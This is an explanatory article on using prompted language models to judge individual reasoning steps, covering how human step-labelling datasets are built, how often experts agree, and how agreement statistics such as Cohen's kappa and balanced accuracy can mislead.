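# Language models as judges of reasoning steps without fine-tuning: agreement with human annotators and reliability

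## What it means to have a language model judge reasoning steps

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. Another language model can read that reasoning and judge whether it is sound. The judge needs no training for this task. Somebody gives it instructions, the problem and the solution, and asks for a verdict. Researchers use the verdicts to compare models, clean up training data and reward models for sound reasoning. They mostly test the verdicts by comparing them with labels from human experts.

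A small example comes from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A language model's solution, slightly reworded, went like this:

1. Tyrion goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times on each trip, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
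2. He goes out 6 face masks a day. Since there are 2 days in a day, that makes 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
3. Final answer: 12.

The final answer, twelve, is correct, but the reasoning is wrong. The solution treats a day as containing two days and gives the number of times someone goes out as six face masks. A program that compares only the last line with an answer key still gives this solution full marks.

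Uesato and colleagues chose the example because it was bad, but it was not a rare case. They had trained the model only on whether its final answers were correct, and human raters found a wrong step in about 20% of its solutions with correct final answers.

Solutions with a right final answer contained wrong steps more often on harder mathematics. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts read solutions by open-weight models. Among those with a right final answer, the share containing a wrong step ranged from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on an olympiad-level set. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Of 154 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error. In 22 of these, the error was in a side remark, in an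 attempt the model abandoned or repaired, or in a calculation where the slip didn't change the answer. In the other two, the argument for the answer itself failed. A student who copies the method could repeat any of the 24 errors, even though they matter little to someone who needs only the answer.

Incorrect working can still lead to a correct answer. Sometimes this is a coincidence. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of cancelling the two 6s in 16/64, which leaves the correct value, 1/4. Sometimes the question makes the error harmless, as when a solver finds x = −5 instead of 5 and the question asks for |x|. In other cases, the solution states the right answer even though the working doesn't lead to it, which they call a miracle step. They suspect memorisation is the cause. When they made a small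 model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed solution that reached the right answer.

### Chains, steps and judges

A reasoning chain is the written sequence of steps by which a model or person reaches an answer. Where one step ends and the next begins is a matter of convention. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) mentions splitting at sentences, at blank lines, or wherever another language model proposes. The choice affects the verdict. If Tyrion's first two lines are treated as one step, the correct 3 × 2 = 6 becomes part of a wrong step.

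The judge sees only the text of the reasoning steps and tries to assess their validity. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines valid steps as those that are correct and consistent with one another. It uses a separate term, faithfulness, for whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

A prompted judge is a general language model told in its prompt to assess reasoning, with no training for that job. (Some papers say "critic" or "monitor" for the same thing.) Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as a formula, here with simpler letters:

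E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to judge, C is the rest of the prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. In zero-shot prompting, C contains only instructions. Prompting with examples adds one or more finished judgments to C for the model to imitate. For example, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) supplied six in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. Neither method changes P's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

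A fine-tuned evaluator, by contrast, has a changed P, because its makers trained the model further to score reasoning. The best-known kind is the process reward model (PRM), which learns from solutions with labelled steps and gives each new step a score or a correct/incorrect label.

### Three things to ask a judge for

The least specific request is to score the quality of the whole chain. Sun and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3 and reserved 3 for solutions with no flaw in the reasoning. The mask solution deserves less than 3, but it is hard to say whether it deserves a 2 or a 1, and a reader could not locate the flaw from either score.

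In the step-label task, the judge marks every step as correct or incorrect. Step 1 is correct and step 2 is incorrect. Step 3 is harder to label because it states the right answer but relies on step 2. Uesato and colleagues labelled each step by whether everything up to that point was correct, which makes step 3 incorrect too. Someone who judges each step by itself would mark it correct. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in algebra, where a solver writes x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then manipulates the 2 without error for half a page. It is unclear whether those later lines should be marked correct or incorrect.

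In the first-error task, the judge avoids the question by naming only the earliest wrong step, or saying that there is none. For Tyrion the answer is step 2, or step 1 in ProcessBench, which counts steps from 0 and uses −1 for "no error". The task does not record any later, independent errors.

Step labels contain the most information. They identify the first error, if there is one, and so show whether the whole chain is sound. But knowing that a chain is unsound doesn't locate the first error, and locating the first error doesn't determine the labels of later steps. Step scores can also be combined into a score for the whole chain. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) does this by multiplying a PRM's probabilities that each step is correct. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9 for Tyrion's three steps, the chain would score 0.17.

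Researchers must also choose how much of a solution to show the judge. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025) provides only the question and the preceding steps as context for each step, so the judge evaluates a step without seeing later steps or the final answer.

### Four meanings of a good step

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four:

- Groundedness: the step is factually true according to the question and any documents that come with it.
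- Validity: the step contains no error of logic or calculation.
- Coherence: earlier steps have already supplied whatever the step relies on.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the right answer.

They illustrate the difference between groundedness and validity with a step that says Albert Einstein died in 1965. The step is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps say he was born in 1879 and died at 76, since 1879 plus 76 is 1955. A step such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the earlier steps don't show where the 42 comes from, even if a reader could work it out and the addition is correct.

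A step can also be true without being grounded in the supplied text. In one case from *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied text, the model used a memorised fact instead of the text. The fact led to the right answer, but the step still counts as an error because the text did not support it. In that benchmark, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported or otherwise unfaithful step ended in the right answer.

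Tyrion's second step fails on groundedness because it says that a day contains two days, which is false and isn't stated in the question. Its validity is arguable, since six masks a day over two days does give twelve, but not for the reason the step gives. The step is reasonably coherent, taking the 6 from step 1 and the 2 from the question, and it is useful because it produces the answer. A judge asked whether the step helps would therefore correctly pass it, while a human asked whether every statement in it is true would correctly fail it.

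Published rules differ in this way. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to look for a step that states something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The first half of that rule is about truth and the second about usefulness. Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim, even if it is harmless or belongs to an idea the solver later drops, but they do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is missing. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) let annotators overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer, but required them to penalise leaps over essential steps. Yeadon and colleagues' rule would fault the solver who wrote −5 for 5 on the way to |x|, but not a solver who left out a derivation and stated its result correctly. The 2025 paper's rule would fault the second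 solver and may excuse the first.

A judge's prompt also defines what counts as a flawed step, whether or not its author thought about the definition. In its prompt, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs the model to report the earliest flawed step even when the final answer is right, and lists guessing and skipped steps among the flaws. If the model's verdicts were compared with labels made under the physics rule, some of the disagreements would arise only because the definitions differ.

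How closely a judge agrees with human annotators also depends on the criterion. Do and colleagues hired mathematics education experts to label steps for coherence and for relevance (whether a step is grounded in the question and needed for the solution), and combined these with existing labels for correctness. On one set of competition problems, GPT-4o (2024) matched the human labels on 92% of steps for correctness and 84% for coherence. Asking about each fault separately is one way to keep such differences visible. The rubric in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) has separate entries for factual errors, logical failures, shortcuts and lucky guesses.

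### Why people want such judges

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. Uesato and colleagues used only one dataset because of the up-front cost of recruiting people who could assess the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels, but used a large process reward model instead of human annotators in follow-up experiments because more human feedback would have cost too much. In the 2026 physics study, the experts got through 174 of 237 solutions before resources ran out. Even highly trained annotators can struggle to judge steps. Zheng and colleagues employed annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who became hesitant on olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so the team eventually gave them reference solutions.

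The other reason is that much reasoning has no short answer to check. A proof consists entirely of its steps, as does an explanation of why a treatment works. Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check answers to become rarer as problems moved into more complex domains. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking steps with a program where possible, by redoing the arithmetic or running a formal proof checker, and they treat judging against a rubric as a fallback that gives weaker evidence. Prompted judges are mainly of interest for the many steps written in ordinary language that no such program can check.

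### Agreement and correctness

If the judge and the humans apply the same rule, high agreement shows that the judge can stand in for those humans on similar material, but not that their judgments are correct.

Consider a task where each item is labeled correct or incorrect. If a human and a judge are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that gave the same label as the human every time would agree on 100% and still be right on only 90%. A flawless judge would agree with the human on 90%, so it would have a lower agreement score despite being more accurate.

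Human labels contain mistakes. Sun and colleagues had 195 American adults grade solutions to grade-school problems. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, the graders noticed 74.5% of the time, so a perfect judge would have agreed with them on only about three quarters of those items. Experts should do better than these lay graders, but they disagree with each other too. The 20% error rate for the model behind the Tyrion solution is an average over raters. It falls to 7.9% if two raters must both object to a solution, and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 physics questions from a well-known benchmark and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically defective.

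Dropping disputed items helps only partly. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed on a verdict. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but a judge's score then covers only the cases where experts can agree, which are probably easier.

A better check is to have people who cannot see the original label review the disagreements. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports doing this with 990 items from three general benchmarks, to find out whether a gap between two judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, came from the judges or from bad labels. Human adjudicators reviewed every item on which at least one judge disagreed with the label, and the gap turned out to be real. They also reviewed a sample of items on which both judges agreed with the label. Without such a sample, a recheck cannot find errors that the judges and the labels share.

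## How human experts label reasoning steps, and how often they agree

A researcher who scores a judge against an existing dataset adopts that dataset's labelling rules. Even experts who follow the same rules often disagree about hard solutions.

### Who labelled what

For *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected labels for 965 short reasoning chains, mostly written by GPT-3, about reading passages, everyday situations and grade-school mathematics. They found it hard to get accurate labels from anonymous crowd workers, even at more than $30 an hour, so they relied on five expert annotators. The experts scored each chain from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence. They also answered nine yes/no questions about errors in the steps, such as whether a step contradicted the context, repeated an earlier step or got a calculation wrong. Each chain took them about two and a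 half minutes on average. The experts found missing steps in 396 chains but arithmetic errors in only 10, too few to show whether a judge is good at noticing such errors.

Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 labels in a dataset called PRM800K. Their labellers marked each step of a mathematics solution as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it brings the solution closer. A neutral step meets the first three criteria but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. In one solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, the first step restates the task, and the labeller marked it neutral. The labeller marked the third step negative because it claims that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, when 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. For about 95% of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

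Before starting this main part of the work, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The team later mixed more test questions into the work and removed people whose quality slipped too far. These checks measured how often labellers agreed with the researchers, not with each other. PRM800K is also a poor guide to how often models make mistakes, because the team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from its latest PRM. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer.

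*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers five kinds of puzzle. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) lists them as Dyck languages (closing a string of brackets), logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, tracking shuffled objects and word sorting. People without special expertise labelled four of the five, with at least three annotators marking only the first wrong step in each chain. Each of these four puzzles has 300 chains, 255 with a wrong answer and 45 with a right one. While labelling the arithmetic chains, the team found that the first step in the example prompt was wrong and that every chain had copied it, so they deleted that step. Otherwise, step one would have been the first error in every arithmetic chain, and a judge could have scored perfectly on these chains by always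 naming it.

*MR-GSM8K* (2023) automatically counted any solution with a wrong final answer as incorrect. Annotators read the solutions with right answers in full to check the reasoning. For each flawed solution, they identified the first wrong step and explained what caused the error and how the reasoning should have gone. These explanations let researchers check whether a judge that picked the right step also correctly explained the error. According to *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), MR-Ben (2024) takes a similar approach to somewhat harder questions, from sources such as the exam collection MMLU.

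Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions that twelve open-weight models wrote for problems from four mathematics collections. They chose the solutions to balance right and wrong final answers. Three experts looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined, until three had named the same step or found no error.

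Pandit and colleagues used stronger solvers and harder problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which had no short answer to check. The team kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Its 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked every step, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. The final labels were "correct" for 1,080 steps (58%). On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, about sixty times as long as a ROSCOE chain, and the project took over 500 hours.

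| Dataset | Annotators | What they marked | Help they had | Steps after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues | Five experts | Two scores from 1 to 5 for the chain; nine yes/no error questions | Source text and question | Labelled; arithmetic judged in isolation |
| PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues | Labellers who passed a 30-question test | Each step positive, neutral or negative | Correct final answer | Mostly unlabelled |
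| BIG-Bench Mistake, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* | At least three people without special expertise per chain | First wrong step | Correct final answer | Unlabelled |
| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | Three to five experts with doctoral-level mathematics per solution | First wrong step | Reference solution and answer | Unlabelled |
| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues | 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees; three review rounds | Each step correct or incorrect | Official solution, internet, software, language models | Incorrect if they build on the error |

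### Choices that change a label

Golovneva and colleagues treated each sentence in a reasoning chain as a step. Lightman and colleagues trained their solver to put each step on a new line, and Pandit and colleagues told theirs to tag each step. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put blank lines almost everywhere, while others put several arguments in one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. The model altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, and the team dropped solutions whose final answer had changed.

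The size of the steps affects how often experts agree. If one expert places the error in sentence 6 of a twelve-sentence solution and another places it in sentence 7, they disagree when every sentence is a step, but agree on step 2 when the solution is divided into three steps of four sentences each. Larger steps also make a judge that guesses at random more likely to be right in the first-error task, because it has four possible answers, counting "no error", instead of thirteen.

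Studies also differ in whether annotators see a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer, which sometimes cleared up misunderstandings, but withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing them towards one method. Pandit and colleagues provided official solutions and warned annotators that other approaches could be equally valid. A reference solution probably makes human labels more accurate, since even doctoral-level experts hesitate on olympiad problems, but a judge working without one has a harder task than annotators who had one. Pandit and colleagues also let annotators consult language models. If annotators relied on a model that is later tested as a judge, its agreement with them would partly reflect its influence on their labels.

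The datasets also differ on whether a true but unjustified step is an error. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Hard2Verify is stricter, because a step that invokes an earlier result gets no credit unless the solution has established that result and its conditions hold. A solver may still write that case 2 follows by an argument similar to case 1's, but the annotator must check that it does. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that takes extensive effort to verify is bad, even if it is true. A long multiplication with the right result could be labeled bad under this rule but correct in ProcessBench.

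Rules about usefulness can be even harder to apply consistently. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the model QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that searches for information and then answers questions. A stronger model relabelled a sample. The two models' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for search steps and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they provide "new useful information". The 0.12 is a rough figure because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample. Both raters were models, but people would probably struggle with the same wording too.

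The choice with the largest effect on step labels is what to do with steps that build on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators this example:

- Step 1: 1 + 1 = 3.
- Step 2: add 5 to the result of step 1, which gives 8.

In Hard2Verify both steps are incorrect, because step 2 depends on step 1. Golovneva and colleagues told annotators to judge the arithmetic of each step in isolation, so step 2 would have no arithmetic error. Similarly, in *BioPRM* (2026), a dataset of laboratory protocols, an error in an early step does not automatically make the unchanged later steps wrong.

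Whether steps that rely on an earlier error count as wrong can have a large effect on a judge's score. If a ten-step solution has an error in step 4 that every later step relies on, the Hard2Verify rule marks steps 4 to 10 as incorrect, so a judge that accepts every step makes seven mistakes. If each step is labeled by itself, the same judge makes one. The share of wrong steps that a judge catches in Hard2Verify therefore depends partly on how well it tracks the consequences of an error, and long solutions with early errors count heavily toward that share.

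Some errors are omissions, so there is no faulty sentence to mark. If a proof in Hard2Verify omits a possible case, annotators mark its last step as incorrect. A judge could detect the omission but mark the step where the missing case should have appeared, and its answer would then not match the label.

### Agreement falls as problems get harder

Zheng and colleagues report how often the first three experts agreed, separately for solutions that ended up with an error label and those that did not. They also report how many solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

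| ProcessBench subset | First three agreed, solution has an error | First three agreed, solution has no error | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement was much lower on solutions with an error, partly because experts had to agree on which step was wrong as well as that the solution was flawed. Two experts who blamed neighbouring steps for the same mistake counted as disagreeing. Harder problems also have longer solutions, which give experts more steps to choose from. But length can't fully explain why experts agreed less on harder problems, because agreement also fell from 95.9% to 80.1% on solutions without an error, where they only had to agree that nothing was wrong.

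These percentages cover only the solutions that the team kept. Across all four subsets, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of those. The team discarded roughly 30% of all the solutions, so the first three experts probably agreed on only about 46% of everything they read.

People agree far more about deliberately planted errors. In *MPBench* (2025), a co-author and two undergraduate volunteers checked 300 items in which a model had inserted mistakes, and agreed more than 95% of the time. Their job was easier than that of the ProcessBench experts, because they knew where the supposed error was and only had to confirm that it was plausible and of the intended type. Their high agreement is therefore weak evidence that people can consistently find natural errors.

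Annotators can also reach agreement by discussing their differences. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), three annotators looked for the first error in solutions to science and logic problems. When they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons in a further round, and the team kept only items with a majority verdict. Annotators can correct oversights this way, but a confident annotator can also persuade the other two of something false. Agreement after such a round is therefore less informative than agreement between people who worked separately.

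### What happens when disputed solutions are thrown out

ProcessBench dropped a solution for lack of agreement when no three of its five experts gave the same answer. At most two experts can have answered "no error" for any such solution, so at least three must have thought it contained an error, but they didn't agree on where it first went wrong.

If the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench are the 70% that were kept, about 1,450 were dropped. ProcessBench contains 2,221 solutions with an error, so it may be missing roughly two in five of the solutions that a majority of experts thought flawed. The estimate is rough because the 30% is approximate and the team also balanced the subsets by final answer.

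Dropping solutions on which the experts disagreed probably makes later scores look better. The acceptance rate on correct items hardly changes, since few of the dropped solutions would have counted as correct. The catch rate on wrong items, however, covers only errors that three experts placed in the same step, and these are likely to be the clearer ones, such as a wrong calculation. Experts are more likely to disagree about errors that develop gradually or gaps in the argument, so more of these are left out of the test. A judge that catches clear errors but misses these would get a score that overstates its ability.

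Counting the dropped solutions against a judge would be unfair, since there is no agreed step for it to identify. But a researcher could still use them for the simpler test of whether a judge detects any error in a solution. By majority vote, every dropped solution would count as containing an error, so a judge that often found no error would be more lenient than the experts.

The drop in a judge's score from grade-school to olympiad problems is probably understated as well. The harder subsets needed a fourth and fifth expert more often, so they presumably lost more solutions, and with them more of their difficult cases.

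The same reasoning applies to the shares of right-answer solutions with a wrong step. If some of the dropped solutions had right answers, most of the experts who labelled each one saw an error in it, so putting these solutions back would raise the shares. The 51.8% figure for Omni-MATH is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for the models and labelling rule that Zheng and colleagues used.

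Other procedures lose difficult items less visibly. In *MM-THEBench* (2026), annotators checked steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for questions with images. After five minutes, they could mark a question as "Too Complex" if it was clearly beyond them, ambiguous or faulty. Hard2Verify's reviewers instead resolved disagreements, which keeps contested steps in the test. Experts initially disagreed about some of its labels, so a judge that loses points on those steps may have given a reasonable answer.

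### Finding mistakes in the labels

Teams usually check their own labels, but the checks are often narrow. Zheng and colleagues checked for one kind of contradiction. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error, so they looked for wrong-answer solutions in which the experts had found none. These were fewer than 1% of cases, mostly at olympiad level, and the team dropped them.

That figure could be higher or lower than the real rate of mistakes in the human labels. Some of these experts may have been right, because the answer key can be wrong, and so can the language model that compared the solutions' answers with it. The check also cannot detect when an expert names the wrong step or misses an error in a solution with a right answer. Missing such an error matters most for testing judges, because a judge that finds it would lose a point.

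Quality thresholds can also be loose. *MM-THEBench* used a model to write its grading rubrics, then had people inspect a 10% sample and required that fewer than 30% break the guidelines. In *PRO-Step*, the research team labelled 50 of the system's runs by hand, and their labels matched QwQ-32B's step labels 84% of the time. Neither check establishes whether the human or the model was right when they disagreed.

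### Labels from a proof checker

For mathematical proofs, a program can replace the human annotator. Lean, a proof assistant, checks proofs written in a formal language and rejects any step that does not follow. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used it to label proofs written in ordinary English. For each theorem, a language model (usually Claude Sonnet 5) wrote numbered steps, each with an English sentence and the matching line of Lean. The model received no feedback from Lean, so it could not repair its mistakes. Lean then checked the formal lines in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. This process labelled 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

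Lean checks the formal line exactly, but the label applies to the English sentence it was translated from. A sound sentence gets the wrong label if the model translated it badly or misused a Lean command. A second model call therefore classified each failure as an error in the mathematics or in the formal writing.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 "correct" labels, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect. In a second audit, it checked failing steps by type. Where the failure seemed to come from how the step was written in Lean, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, and the team removed all proofs of this kind. In each of the two largest remaining types, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. The team thinks most of these are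 correct steps whose Lean version failed for formal reasons. However, Claude Opus 5 may have missed some real errors, and no human experts took part in the audits. The "correct" labels look reliable, but a substantial share of the "incorrect" ones may be wrong.

Lean labelling treats every step after the first failure as incorrect, even if it does not depend on the failed step, which is harsher than the rule in Hard2Verify. If an argument stops too early, its last step is labelled incorrect. One proof in the team's 200-proof test set breaks off after nineteen steps, and the last step only names a sum. Four commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of Claude (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), accepted all nineteen steps. The proof is incomplete, but a human could reasonably say that step 19 is fine and that the problem is the missing continuation. The four models labelled every step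 correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs, and in one set of runs all four mislabelled at least one step in the same 26 proofs.

Labelling conventions may also explain a result from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Lean labels and another on PRM800K's human labels. The Lean-trained copy did better on four of five test sets, but on ProcessBench it scored 74.9 and the other copy 83.0, on a scale that combines the acceptance rate on correct solutions with the catch rate on wrong ones. The team thinks most of this gap comes from labelling convention, though it has not tested the idea directly. Training on Lean labels teaches a model to flag the first unjustified step, but in ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, so the Lean-trained model would flag errors too early.

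There is some evidence for this. In a longer training run, the number of errors flagged before the ProcessBench label rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. But the training data changed between the first two counts, and other explanations would produce the same pattern. If many of the "incorrect" Lean labels belong to sound steps, a model trained on them would also learn to flag errors too early, whatever the convention. PRM800K also has another advantage here, since its solutions resemble the short ones in ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest an audit of the steps flagged early. The convention would be the likelier cause if experts found real gaps at those steps, and wrong Lean labels would be the likelier cause if they found none.

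## How agreement between a judge and human annotators is calculated

Suppose human annotators label 100 reasoning steps, 90 as correct and 10 as wrong. Two judges then label the same steps. Judge A accepts all 100. Judge B accepts 81 of the 90 correct steps and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Humans say correct | Humans say wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 90 | 10 |
| Judge A rejects | 0 | 0 |
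| Judge B accepts | 81 | 2 |
| Judge B rejects | 9 | 8 |

Judge B is more useful, since Judge A could give its verdicts without reading anything. But Judge A scores higher on several of the statistics that researchers report, including the simplest one.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which the judge and the humans give the same label. (Researchers call it accuracy when they treat the human labels as the truth.)

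- Judge A: (90 + 0) / 100 = 90%
- Judge B: (81 + 8) / 100 = 89%

Judge B correctly labels eight more of the wrong steps than Judge A, but nine fewer of the correct steps. Raw agreement weights every step equally, so Judge B scores lower, even though the eight are most of the wrong steps and the nine are only a tenth of the correct steps.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance if each rater kept the same overall acceptance rate but handed out the labels at random. With p_o for raw agreement and p_e for chance agreement, the formula is:

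κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The humans accept 90% of the steps and Judge A accepts 100%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This equals the raw agreement, and kappa is 0. Judge B accepts 83 steps and rejects 17:

- p_e = 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.764
- κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53

A negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance. Several published scales label ranges of positive values with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

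Kappa's main weakness is that it depends on the mix of labels. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example in which two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), saying yes to 52 and no to one, but kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then changed the 53 agreements to 27 yeses and 26 noes. Kappa rose to 0.77, although the vets still disagreed about seven dogs.

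Judge B's kappa changes in the same way if the judge keeps accepting 90% of correct steps and catching 80% of wrong ones while the share of correct steps varies:

| Share of steps that are correct | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rejected steps that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 89% |
| 90% | 89% | 0.53 | 47% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.12 | 7% |

Researchers disagree about what to do when one label is much more common than the other. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa on the grounds that it is robust to such imbalance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because imbalance can lower kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason. Kappa does identify a judge that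 accepts everything, but it can fall from 0.70 to 0.12 without any change in the judge, so it is hardly robust. The fall is still meaningful because, as the last column of the table shows, most of Judge B's rejections are false alarms when nearly all steps are correct.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports two substitutes for kappa. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) equals 2p_o − 1, which is raw agreement on a different scale. It gives Judge A 0.80 and Judge B 0.78. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' acceptance rates. It gives Judge A 0.89 and Judge B 0.86. The paper uses these statistics to check human annotators, who presumably did read the items. They would be a poor way to choose between judges, since both favour Judge A, which could have produced its labels without reading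 the items.

### Separate rates for correct and wrong steps

A simple remedy is to calculate one rate for each kind of step:

- Acceptance rate on correct items (TPR) = correct items accepted / all correct items
- Catch rate on wrong items (TNR) = wrong items rejected / all wrong items

Judge A has a true positive rate (TPR) of 100% and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0%, while Judge B has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%. Neither rate depends on how many correct and wrong items the test contains, as long as the items of each kind are equally difficult.

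Two statistics combine the rates into one number. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary average, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2
- Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Judge A has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0. Judge B has a balanced accuracy of 85% and a balanced F1 of 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.85. Balanced F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a judge that misses nearly all errors scores low even if it accepts nearly all correct steps.

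Balanced F1 is easy to confuse with the ordinary F1 score because ProcessBench calls it F1. Ordinary F1 combines recall, the share of relevant items that a judge picks out, with precision, the share of the items it picks out that are relevant. Its value depends on which label counts as relevant. Judge A scores 0.95 and Judge B 0.94 when "correct" is the relevant label, but they score 0 and 0.59 when "wrong" is.

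| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 89% |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary F1 for "correct" | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary F1 for "wrong" | 0 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Balanced F1 | 0 | 0.85 |

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) argues for balanced accuracy when a judge is used to compare models. Suppose that one model gets 90% of its steps right and another gets 80%. Judge B would accept 83% of the first model's steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 76% of the second's, so the measured gap is 7 points instead of 10. In general, the measured gap is the true gap times TPR + TNR − 1, which is called Youden's J. J is 0.7 for Judge B and 0 for Judge A, which would accept every step from both models. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as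 J.

The choice of statistic can also change which of two useful judges scores higher. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 model responses violated a safety policy. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The first judge has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but the second has higher raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85). Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is also higher for the second judge (0.42 against 0.38). The first judge is better for comparing models, but the second may be better if a person has to read everything the judge rejects, because it raises about half as many false alarms.

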